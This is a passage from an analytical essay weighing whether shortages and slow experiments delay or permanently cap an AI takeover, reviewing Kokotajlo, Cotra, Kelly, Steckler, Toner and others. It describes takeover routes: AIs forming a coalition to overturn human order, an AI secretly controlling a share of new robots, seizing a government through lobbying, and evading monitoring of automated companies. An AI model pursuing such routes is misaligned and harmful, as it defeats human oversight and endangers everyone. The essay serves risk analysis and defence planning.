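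Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For instance, he thinks Germany in 1939 would have had roughly a 90% chance of beating the entire world of about 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead would be enough if technology advanced ten times as fast, and a 0.3-year lead if it advanced a hundred times as fast. Leads of that size are fairly common. For example, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even though it had spies in the American project.

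Kokotajlo then argues that such a lead could survive. Speeding up technology in this way would not make it leak proportionally faster, because spies and employees would still be human. In his scenario, a leading company stops sharing its discoveries but still benefits from everyone else's. He says a six-month lead would then equal a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the pace, it would equal 5 to 50 years. By his standard of 30 years, six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

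Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and the military comparison has a weakness. A 30-year lead may matter less today than in 1910, because nuclear weapons let a much weaker country threaten unacceptable damage. A country with nuclear missiles from the 1990s could still destroy its opponent's cities unless the opponent's newer technology could stop every missile.

He later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he writes that "my original argument was wrong", because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in calendar time. Suppose a company has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so they need three years to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the company would need to be 3,000 ideas ahead.

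Kokotajlo compares two AI projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The same is true of the projects if each advances by its own discoveries. If 90% of their acceleration comes from ideas that everyone can use, the gap in time shrinks, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

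The same distinction affects Cotra's yardstick. If technology advances 200 times as fast, a six-month lead equals 100 years of progress at the old pace only if rivals still need six months to catch up. If the acceleration comes from discoveries that everybody shares, they may catch up in less than a day, and the lead still equals only six months of progress at the old pace. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

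Whether a company keeps its lead depends largely on where the research happens. Software research by AI copies inside one company is easy to keep private, so a lead could last while that research accelerates. A company that needs new machines, materials and experiments has to work with suppliers, laboratories and builders, and some of what it knows will reach its rivals through them. Physical bottlenecks may therefore help rivals both by slowing progress and by spreading knowledge. Kokotajlo guesses that a single company could still gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

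Kokotajlo also thinks the leader might not have to defeat anyone by force. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead of the others to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often gained control of large ones. He imagined a company, or the AIs that control it, taking over the American government through lobbying and activism. Such a plan might need very little new physical technology, so slow laboratories and factories would do little to prevent it.

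A lead of, say, six months between companies also protects nobody if their AIs cooperate. In the discussion below his review, Kokotajlo says he has in mind a scenario in which powerful AI systems form a coalition and overturn the existing order together. People would have to notice the coalition and break it up before the point of no return, possibly while relying on some of its members for their defence.

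## Whether defenders can turn a delay into a lasting limit

If shortages and slow experiments hold an AI back for years, people could use the time to close its route to power altogether. For that to work, four things have to be true:

1. The AI's build-up is visible while it is still under way.
2. People understand that what they see is dangerous.
3. They can act before the point of no return.
4. Their action closes the route for good.

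Even if each premise has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. A longer delay also helps some premises more than others. According to a Princeton summary of a talk on Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links, explosive growth from AI may be 75 years away, which may give humanity time to deal with inequality, political problems and existential risk. Seventy-five years is ample time to pass laws, but it may not help people notice a danger that looks like a profitable business opportunity.

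### Seeing the build-up

An AI that had to build its own industry would leave plenty of traces, because mines, power stations and chip factories take up land, use a lot of electricity and can be photographed by satellites. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post that takes such scenarios seriously, describes an AI that rules one country through human puppets. It would be most exposed to outside attack while it was building its robots, so it would have to build them quickly and, at first, in secret, which would be hard to do in a construction programme.

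But the AI might not need a construction programme of its own. Suppose companies make a million robots this year and double their output every year. An AI that secretly controls 1% of the robots they make would have 310,000 after five years, without ever increasing its share. Everyone would see the factories, but satellite images can't show whose orders the robots will follow.

Defenders could instead track the AI systems' behaviour and catch them in the act. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this idea among common objections. The institute calls such objections reasonable but vague, and adds that short accounts of the danger are just as vague.

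Even a mediocre monitoring test can be useful if a hostile AI's assets grow slowly, because investigators then have time to work through the false alarms. Suppose one of 10,000 automated companies works for a hostile AI, and a test catches 95% of such companies but also flags 2% of honest ones. The test will produce about 200 false alarms and probably one correct one. If investigators can check ten companies a week, they need about 20 weeks to check every flagged company. In that time the AI's assets grow by about 30% if they double every year, but to about 24 times their original size if they double every month.

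### Recognising a danger that is also useful

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how people could lose control of AI without anyone intending harm. If AI seems to make better or cheaper decisions than people, companies may replace board members with it, and governments may do the same with policymakers and military commanders. Its work then becomes too hard for people to check, so they rely on other AI systems to audit it. Eventually AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight.

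A delay may not help much here, because each step looks sensible and there may never be an event that alarms people. A delay could even make things worse. A hospital that has used an AI for a month can switch it off and go back to its old routine, but after ten years the people who knew that routine may have retired.

On the other hand, a slow threat gives more warnings. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed the public what such systems can do, and they did fairly little damage. If more incidents follow over ten years, people will find it harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

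The history of smoking supports both sides. Many countries eventually cut smoking, but Bernardi and colleagues point out that this took decades after people widely understood the harm. Late laws could still help smokers, but they could not help a society that had already handed its army to a hostile AI. People would have to understand the danger much earlier relative to the harm.

### Bottlenecks that hold back the defenders

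Defenders have to build, test and agree on things too, and people don't think faster when technology advances faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that technology advanced at its usual pace from 1925 to 2025 but everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In another version, all of history runs ten times as fast, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

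The table shows which side various bottlenecks would probably favour.

| Bottleneck | Position of a hostile AI | Position of defenders | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Has to rent, steal or infiltrate them | Own them and can switch them off | Defenders, unless the AI already controls them |
| Factories and robots | Has to buy, build or hijack them | Own them | Defenders, with the same exception |
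| Basic science that both sides need | Waits for results | Wait for the same results | Neither |
| Medical testing | Can use a weapon without safety trials | Have to show that a vaccine is safe | The AI |
| Consent | Can deceive people or ignore them | Have to pass laws and sign treaties | The AI |

Shortages tend to favour whoever already has the scarce resource. People own nearly all the world's chips, factories and weapons, so at present shortages mostly favour them. Slow procedures, however, tend to give an advantage to anyone willing to skip them.

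AI can also speed up the defence, but perhaps not the part that takes longest. Suppose an attack takes ten months of research and six of building, while the defence takes four months of research, six of building and eight of negotiation between governments. The attack is ready after 16 months and the defence after 18, two months too late. If AI makes research ten times as fast on both sides, the attack takes 7 months and the defence 14.4, which is more than seven months too late. If the governments had negotiated in advance, the defence would be ready in 6.4 months, shortly before the attack. Speeding up research on both sides can therefore make the defenders' position worse unless they have already dealt with the steps that AI can't speed up.

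Defenders can also cause failures by rushing repairs. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that some of the week's computer failures happened because organisations had to repair their software so quickly that the repairs crashed it. An attacker who caused enough panic might get defenders to do some of the damage themselves.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

Defenders have more time when a dangerous ability starts out expensive. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and Bernardi and colleagues report that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. So a few rich companies usually have a new ability before criminals and terrorists can get it.

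Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She says people can use it to prepare for what bad actors will soon be able to do, for example by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and helping power companies improve their computer security.

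Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the open release of a dangerous model, so the buffer ends later, or researchers can forecast the danger sooner, so it starts earlier. Suppose a clear warning comes six months before the first model that could help a novice make a virus, and anyone can download such a model 18 months after the first one appears. The buffer lasts 24 months, which is too short if a new vaccine plant takes 30 months to build. A warning six months earlier or a release six months later would make it long enough.

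Toner says the argument covers misuse by people, not takeover by AI. During the buffer, defenders have better AI than the attackers, but that advantage disappears if the best AI is itself the attacker. Some of the preparations would still be useful. For example, a firm that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one whether a terrorist or an AI placed it.

Bernardi and colleagues have a broader framework, which covers loss of control as well as misuse. They divide adaptation into avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it when it happens, and remedying the damage afterwards. A country could prepare for an attack on the power grid, for instance, by detecting intruders early, using AI to repair software flaws, and giving hospitals backup power. One way to avoid a harmful use is to limit an AI system's access to key resources, or to the equipment it needs to carry out its plan, which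 would mean deliberately maintaining a bottleneck that first arose by accident.

They also describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, and measure whether it worked. If one cycle takes two years, a ten-year delay allows five attempts, while an 18-month delay is too short for even one. This is probably the best general reason to value a long delay, since first attempts at regulating a new technology often go wrong.

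Both Toner and Bernardi's group want defenders to use the best available AI, for example to find and fix software flaws before weaker systems can exploit them. This works only if the defending AI is loyal. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Cotra compares using AI for defense to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars, and expects every country's military to eventually depend entirely on AI for protection against other countries' AI. If the systems on both sides are hostile to people, they might form a coalition like the one Kokotajlo imagines. Developers probably train them in similar ways, so they could well share the same flaws.

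### Slow to build and quick to break

The delay that helps defenders may not apply to destruction. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. AI has to remove the vast majority of weak links to make the economy grow much faster, but damaging one may be enough to do serious harm. His example is an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering, which a bad actor could use to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

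The constant-elasticity formula shows the same asymmetry. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and nobody switches tasks.

| Change to one of the ten tasks | Effect on total output |
|---|---|
| It becomes infinitely productive | +11% |
| It becomes ten times as productive | +10% |
| It becomes a tenth as productive | −47% |
| It stops completely | −100% |

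A national electricity grid is a useful test of Jones's argument because it takes decades to build. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The attack was quick, though the hackers had spent months preparing inside the companies' networks. Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and switching the equipment back on by hand. So an attack on a link may disable it only briefly. The outage would have lasted far longer if the hackers had destroyed large transformers, which can take two years or more to replace, or if the grid had been too automated for anyone to run by hand.

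The codes that protect bank accounts and software updates may be a worse case, because a code can fail on the day somebody finds a way to break it, while its replacement has to reach every device. In 2024, American officials published the first standards for codes that should resist quantum computers. They planned to retire the old codes by 2035, because so many devices have them built in. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* in early December that US security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid switch to the new codes after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity.

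An attacker can also choose which of a company's suppliers to attack. If a company depends on 100 suppliers and each has a 99% chance of resisting an attack, the chance that all of them resist is 37%. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* that people hired to test security had got into Anthropic's internal messages through flaws in other companies' products. He noted that friendly hackers had carried out most of the important hacks up to then, and called this "borrowed time".

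Jones's argument is strongest for people who want to cause damage and for an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. An AI that wants to survive and still depends on the grid has a reason to leave it alone. Defenders can also add spare links. If an attack has a 10% chance of disabling a power supply, attacks on two independent supplies disable both only 1% of the time. But if both run the same software, one flaw can disable both.

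Jones still thinks the slow arrival of the benefits gives people time to prepare. In slides for a February 2026 talk, he values a life at $10 million, as economists commonly do, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over two decades, that justifies spending about 5% of national income a year. Jones admits that this ignores how much the spending would reduce the risk, but he thinks $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American income, is easy to justify. He also asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to subsidise safety.

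### Taking over an army

Ruling a country is much harder than damaging it. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) argues that AI is unlikely to defeat or deter the world's militaries. Steckler sees three ways an AI could try: taking control of weapons that armies already have, manufacturing its own, or persuading or threatening leaders into ordering their forces to stand down.

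Steckler describes the first obstacle from experience. He once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment, and he writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which is generally offline and under guard, and even today's drones need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

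Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler expects the world to become more aware of AI's dangers while the military modernises.

This is good evidence that an AI could not take control of today's armed forces by hacking alone. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because the cavalry did eventually get tanks. Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable but argues that an AI is unlikely to overcome them all. If a takeover needed five independent steps with a 60% chance each, it would succeed only 8% of the time. But Steckler describes three alternative routes, and an AI would need only one of them to work. If each route needed five such steps, the chance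 that at least one worked would be 22%, and if each step had an 80% chance, it would be 70%. The steps are probably not independent, because an AI that can manage the first few is more likely to manage the rest.

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues the opposite, that advanced AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if it had that goal. Physical security is less effective against Steckler's third route. For example, a helicopter with no internet connection can't stop an AI if its pilot obeys an order to stay on the ground.

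An army might become vulnerable before it automates everything. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that today thousands of officers and soldiers can refuse an illegal order. If autonomous weapons replace them, a single hack, coup or misaligned system at the top could redirect a decisive share of the force.

Torges suggests borrowing three kinds of safeguard from nuclear weapons. Codes can confirm that an order is genuine, separate systems can limit how many weapons one compromised computer controls, and a rule can require more than one party to approve the use of force. He expects commanders to welcome the first two, which protect their control, but often to resist the third, which restricts it. But the approval rule is the one that would help if the commander were the problem or had been deceived by an AI.

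If Steckler is right, people already have a strong defence and mainly need to avoid giving it up. They have it partly because procurement is slow. It would be more reliable if governments decided to keep people in control of most weapons, though an army under that policy might lose to a rival with faster machines.

### Keeping the route closed

Some defences need to succeed only once. When programmers fix a software flaw on every machine, nobody can use that flaw again, although others may exist. But denying an AI a resource caps its power only while the denial lasts. Guards, inspectors and export controls have to keep working every year, and an AI or its helpers may need to get past them only once.

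Denial also tends to get harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls to about a third each year. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, the same system would need the following numbers later, even if chips themselves never improved:

| Years from now | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 410 |
| 10 | 2 |

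Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they can't search every house for two. Toner compares this to a world in which an atomic bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone who owns a large enough plot of land is a suspect because of the traces in the soil. As the amount needed falls, restrictions become more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks chip controls are much more realistic when the aim is to limit who can build the most advanced systems, which still need enormous computing clusters. If a takeover requires the most advanced AI, these controls could delay it, but only until the same ability needs little computing power.

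The table assumes that people keep improving the algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while people keep using today's safe systems. To keep the number of chips needed from falling, such an agreement would have to restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware, and research is easier to hide than a data centre.

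Rivalry could also end the enforcement. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo predicts that competition between the United States and China will override normal safety considerations. He sees physical infrastructure as the main bottleneck once human-level AI exists in data centres, and expects the economy to transform rapidly to remove it. If he is right, people would remove the bottleneck themselves, because each country would want to have the factories first.

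An agreement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has about an even chance of surviving for 34 years, which might be long enough. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last only until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. The requirement that a defence close the route "for good" is therefore stricter than necessary, provided that people use the time to learn how to build AI they can trust. If they don't, they will face the same danger when the agreement ends, and by then building dangerous AI may take far fewer chips.

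## Whether critics and proponents disagree about speed or possibility

Few of the best-known critics say outright whether they expect shortages to delay a dangerous AI or to stop it for good, and some of their sentences can be read either way.

### What Kelly's arguments support

Most of Kelly's claims are about timing. He opens his essay on The Technium by telling readers not to worry about the Singularity "in your lifetime". He writes that experiments on living things take "calendar time" and that nobody should expect instant discoveries in "the minute, hour, day or year" when a smarter-than-human AI appears. He hopes that AI will speed up discovery a good deal. None of these claims implies a limit on what AI could eventually do.

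Near the end, though, Kelly calls the Singularity an illusion, "always 'near' but never arriving". He seems to mean that nobody will experience the change as a single event, although the phrase on its own describes a cap. Two sentences later, he writes that people will one day realise the Singularity "already happened". This reading also fits his initial definition of the Singularity as a point beyond which people can't imagine what comes next. That point recedes as people advance, so they can keep making progress without ever reaching it.

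In another sentence of the same passage, Kelly writes that the personal nanotechnology, brain upgrades and immortality people had expected at once "did not come", and that other benefits came instead. He could mean that they didn't come at once or that they never came. He probably means the first, because earlier in the essay he writes that many generations of experiments must happen before anyone gains immortality, which suggests that someone eventually could.

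Kelly's arguments support some of these claims much better than others. If experiments on cells take at least days, no AI will cure ageing within hours of being built. The claim that it won't happen "in your lifetime" also depends on how many experiments have to follow one another. A reader who was 30 when Kelly published the essay in 2008 and who lives to 85 will die in 2063. Kelly allows that smarter-than-human AI could exist by 2045, which would leave 18 years. If each round of experiments on ageing lasts as long as a mouse lives, about two and a half years, there is time for seven rounds. A reader who was 10 in 2008 and also lives to 85 would have 38 years, enough for 15 rounds.

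Seven rounds may well be too few to make anyone immortal, and 15 may be too. But Kelly doesn't say how many rounds are needed, and his claim covers the whole Singularity, not just immortality. A technology that needed 40 rounds of 30 days each would be ready in 3.3 years, well within either reader's lifetime. Kelly offers no argument for "never". The collider comes closest, but it supports only a cap that lasts until somebody builds the machine.

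### What Yudkowsky and Soares concede

Yudkowsky and Soares grant Kelly's main point. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, and even brilliant ones "must occasionally wait for experimental results to come back". The site concludes only that this limit on how quickly an AI can act is "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem". Both sides therefore agree that the AI would have to wait, but disagree about how often and for how long.

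Much therefore depends on the word "occasionally". The site lists many ways to shorten or avoid the wait, but it introduces each with "often" or "sometimes" and gives no estimate of how much waiting would remain.

Its best historical evidence is Einstein's general theory of relativity. By the site's count, the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers photographed stars near the sun during the eclipse of May 1919 and measured how far the sun's gravity had bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares think this wait did not hold back real progress. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so careful thinkers could accept it before the eclipse.

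The details partly support them. Einstein published the finished theory in November 1915, so the eight years presumably run from 1911, when he first calculated a bending of starlight that astronomers could hope to measure. His 1911 figure was half the correct value. He found the correct value in 1915 by reasoning, before anyone had managed to measure the bending.

But Einstein could rely on reasoning because other people had already done a lot of observing. Astronomers had tracked Mercury for generations, and Urbain Le Verrier had reported the oddity in its orbit in 1859. Kelly argues that researchers on ageing don't yet have enough of the right data. Einstein's success shows that a great mind can get more out of existing records than others do, but it is weaker evidence about fields where the records don't exist.

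The site also suggests quicker tests of relativity. A civilisation with space flight, for example, could have checked the clocks on satellites in less than a day. But in 1915 the first satellite was still 42 years away. An experiment that takes a day may need decades of construction first. A superintelligence might build the equipment much faster, but the two sides disagree about how much faster.

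### The 2013 reply

*Think Twice*, an unsigned blog post from January 2013, answers Kelly at much greater length. It asks how much data a mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether it can collect data faster than people are used to. Both questions are about speed, because the answers determine how long a discovery takes.

The post illustrates how little data a mind may need with a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels. A computer can store that picture in about 168 bits. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, so the picture only had to help them pick his face out of the many they remembered. They would have learned very little about a stranger from a picture that small. In science, too, a small amount of new data is most useful when a mind already knows most of the possible answers.

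The evidence about faster research comes mainly from the Second World War. The post credits those six years with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and its guess is that innovation ran three to four times as fast as before. At that pace, a century of progress would take 25 to 33 years, which is a big change but not a sudden one. Some of these inventions were also well under way before the war. Britain had a chain of working radar stations by 1939, and the first jet aircraft flew a few days before the fighting began. Where research did speed up, governments had usually supplied factories and people as well as ideas, so Kelly could use the same example to support his case. The American atomic bomb project, for example, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

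*Think Twice* also expects robots to run smaller experiments, and more of them at once. It describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also suggests that an AI could drop a speck of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A weight takes about 3.4 seconds to fall 56 metres and 0.014 seconds to fall a millimetre, so the small version is over 200 times quicker. Shrinking the experiment saves time with falling objects, but Kelly's example was a living cell, which is slow even though it is already tiny.

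According to the post, a mind running ten million times faster than a human one would measure time differently, perhaps in microseconds. To that mind, a 30-day experiment would feel like more than 800,000 years, but it would still take 30 days.

The post's one argument about possibility is that "a lesser intelligence cannot place definite limits" on what a higher one can achieve, except perhaps by appeal to the laws of physics. This is a fair objection to anyone who is sure that some technology is out of reach, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that it is within reach, as the post admits in the case of immortality. The post ends by predicting that superintelligent scientists will far outperform human ones, which may be right but doesn't follow from human ignorance of the limits.

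In one place, it also wrongly describes Kelly as expecting much faster minds to make little difference to science. He expects a difference, though not an instant one. The critique also accepts that an AI would still need physical experiments to check its models. Kelly and his critic therefore agree more than the tone of either piece suggests.

### The critics of 2026

The programmer George Hotz (geohot) once believed in a sudden takeoff but changed his mind after he started making electronics. "You cannot take over the world with tokens", he writes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) Suppliers send the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, a boat from China takes three weeks, and a factory needs three months to make a chip. He calls all these problems manageable, which makes them delays. He also thinks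 that machines, or some hybrid, are "long term probably the successor species to humanity", though he doesn't suggest that they would win a war. So he doesn't expect shortages to keep people in charge forever.

Ramez Naam, the sceptic of self-improving AI whose essay Noah Smith published in September, puts a number on his doubts. Naam estimates that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He uses a model by Cunningham and colleagues, who calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the effects of its steps. At a strength of 1, each improvement leads to another of the same size. A loop that is five to ten times too weak has a strength r of 0.1 to 0.2, so an improvement of 1% leads to another of 0.1% to 0.2%, then a smaller one, and so on. The total is

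1% × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1% / (1 − r)

or between 1.11% and 1.25%. On Naam's figures, then, the feedback adds 11% to 25% to whatever progress comes from other sources.

That is an estimate of how strong the loop is today. Cunningham and colleagues agree that it is too weak now but think it is getting stronger. If its strength doubled every year, it would reach 1 in roughly two to three years. Their most generous figures already put it within a factor of two of 1. Naam's conclusion allows for the loop getting stronger. He expects very rapid progress, sees no sign of an explosion "anytime soon", and says he could be wrong. Smith, introducing the essay, adds that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion.

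Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, comes closer to describing a cap. He argues that running more copies of an AI in parallel solves many problems faster but does much less to help it solve harder ones, and that those gains "may even saturate". He notes that OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. But a company short of chips for experiments would show the same pattern even if its AI agents were excellent. Naam is also writing about copies of today's models, so the cap is at most conditional, because a better model might remove it.

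The wider argument about an intelligence explosion is also mostly about timing. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises both camps. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each further step requires more resources. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem within a few years. Smith has come to doubt that this is the right argument to have. If he is right about 2040, the two camps disagree about little more than the next fourteen years.

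Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about medicine and works on clinical trial policy, sounds more absolute. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues that a lack of intelligence often won't be what limits progress, "no matter how 'intelligent' AI becomes". Trials take about seven years and cost over a billion dollars per drug. For decades, the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell while scientists' tools improved enormously. Doctors recently saved a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing treatment made for him alone, but high manufacturing costs, due partly to regulation, make it hard to do the same for other children.

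This is strong evidence that smarter science alone doesn't bring cures quickly, but it isn't evidence of a cap. Teslo doesn't treat the rules as a cap either, since she spends her time trying to get them changed. Someone from an AI company told her that AI would soon be persuasive enough to get past political obstacles. She was unconvinced, but they both assumed the obstacles could be overcome.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, turn this attitude into a research programme. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. They treat finding a bottleneck as a "starting point" for working out how to remove it, for instance by testing drugs faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on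 open-ended ones. Expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents, but the three researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, which suggests they don't consider the result final.

Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, went further the year before in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they rejected the picture of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. Their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting or persuasion describes a real cap, though only on some skills.

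In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips. He thinks companies could automate some of the research behind current models in two or three years. But he doesn't expect any of this to make the models "dramatically different in nature", and he doubts that they will have economically valuable superhuman skills outside mathematics and coding. He expects much of the progress to come from easy savings, which companies will use up in a few years as they approach the limits of their chips. Further gains would then depend on designing chips and models together, which takes longer. He had argued in March, in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), that AI does improve itself but that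 this doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

Lambert could mean either that general superintelligence will never come or only that present methods won't produce it, so the table marks his position on a cap as uncertain.

| | Delay | Conditional cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, The Technium | Experiments take "calendar time" | No new physics without a collider | "Never arriving", with no argument for it |
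| If Anyone Builds It | Yes, but shorter than people think | None | None |
| *Think Twice* | Yes, but AI can shorten it | None | Perhaps the laws of physics |
| geohot | Parts, shipping and chipmaking | None | The laws of physics |
| Naam | No explosion "anytime soon" | Copies of today's models may stop adding much | None |
| Teslo | Trials take about seven years | Some treatments are unaffordable under present rules | None |
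| Kapoor and colleagues | People and organisations change slowly | None | None |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute | Society adopts AI slowly | None | Forecasting and persuasion |
| Lambert | Better chips take longer than better software | Savings on existing chips run out | Possibly general superintelligence |

### Is it all about takeoff speed?

Most of the claims in the table concern delay, as Cotra would have predicted. In her post proposing to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, she wrote that the dispute over AI risk is "secretly still mostly about timelines". Ten years ago, people argued about when human-level AI would arrive. Now even many sceptics expect it soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

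She warns in a footnote that the people who give the earliest dates for human-level AI often have a weaker kind of AI in mind. Two people may both say "2028" when one means a useful office assistant and the other means a machine that can do any scientist's thinking. It takes longer to get from the assistant to superintelligence, so the first person seems to expect a slower takeoff even if they both agree about what happens after the stronger machine appears.

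Cotra's diagnosis fits Kelly, Hotz and Naam well. It also fits her debate with Timothy Lee, which was mostly about dates.

Cotra herself makes it harder to describe the disagreement as one about speed, because she suspects that most sceptics think "there will be no takeoff at all". On this view, AI speeds up research only modestly, or just keeps it from slowing down. That is hard to call a slow takeoff, but it isn't a cap either. Cotra mentions people who expect AI to sustain economic growth of 2% a year for a while longer, or to add half a percentage point. If such growth lasted 200 years, the economy would be 52 times as large at 2%, and about 140 times as large at 2.5%. Someone who expects growth to continue like that is still predicting enormous power, but too late for anyone alive today to see it.

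Critics who deny that more time would help disagree with proponents about possibility, not just speed. Narayanan and Kapoor propose a limit on forecasting that, if it exists, would be the same in a thousand years. Lambert expects fast progress but doubts that it leads to general superintelligence. Kelly himself later called superhuman AI a myth. Jake Steckler's doubts about AI defeating the world's armies depend partly on how quickly AI improves and partly on how strong the defenders are.

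Two people who agree about all of this can also still disagree about the danger, if one expects a powerful AI to be hostile and the other expects it to do as it is told. Forecasts of takeoff speed would not resolve that disagreement.

### Three questions

Disagreements about possibility are easy to miss because most arguments are about the next few years. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that AI could overpower every government within ten years, while Ben and Carla both say 5%. For the next 200 years, Ben says 60% and Carla still says 5%. Ben therefore disagrees with Ann about speed and with Carla about possibility.

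Three questions would usually show what two people disagree about:

1. Would you expect the same outcome after 200 years?
2. If AI got the missing resource tomorrow, what would still hold it back?
3. By what year will AI be able to run its whole supply chain without people?

Asking whether the limits would still hold in 200 years distinguishes a delay from a cap. Nothing in Kelly's or Hotz's arguments gives a reason to think the limits they describe would last that long. The defenders will also have had 200 years to improve, so "the same outcome" should mean that AI could overpower the people and machines opposing it at that time, rather than those of 2026.

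One can test whether a cap is conditional by asking whether it would remain if the missing resource were supplied. If trials were cheap and quick, the obstacle Teslo describes would mostly disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that even with unlimited chips and laboratories, an AI would forecast elections no better than a trained person. Someone who keeps naming more missing resources may be describing a long series of delays, and can then say how long each would take.

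The question about the supply chain asks people for a date instead of a vague "soon". Cotra's and Lee's answers, for example, are about 40 years apart. If two people give similar answers to all three questions but still support different policies, they probably disagree about something else, such as whether AI will be hostile or how quickly governments can act.

### What each side gains from vagueness

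A critic who never says whether shortages would delay AI's power or cap it can defend a modest claim while benefiting from a bold one. Hardly anyone can deny that experiments take time, but the much more appealing conclusion that readers can relax follows only if the danger is very distant or impossible. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this kind of argument after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose owner lives in the pleasant courtyard and retreats to the tower when attacked. People can argue this way without meaning to.

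Being vague about whether shortages delay advanced AI or cap it also makes for bigger alliances. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2080 and someone who expects it never can both sign a letter against restrictions in 2026, as long as they don't have to give their reasons. Proponents can benefit from vagueness too, because a prediction that the Singularity is near can't be refuted in any particular year if it gives no date.

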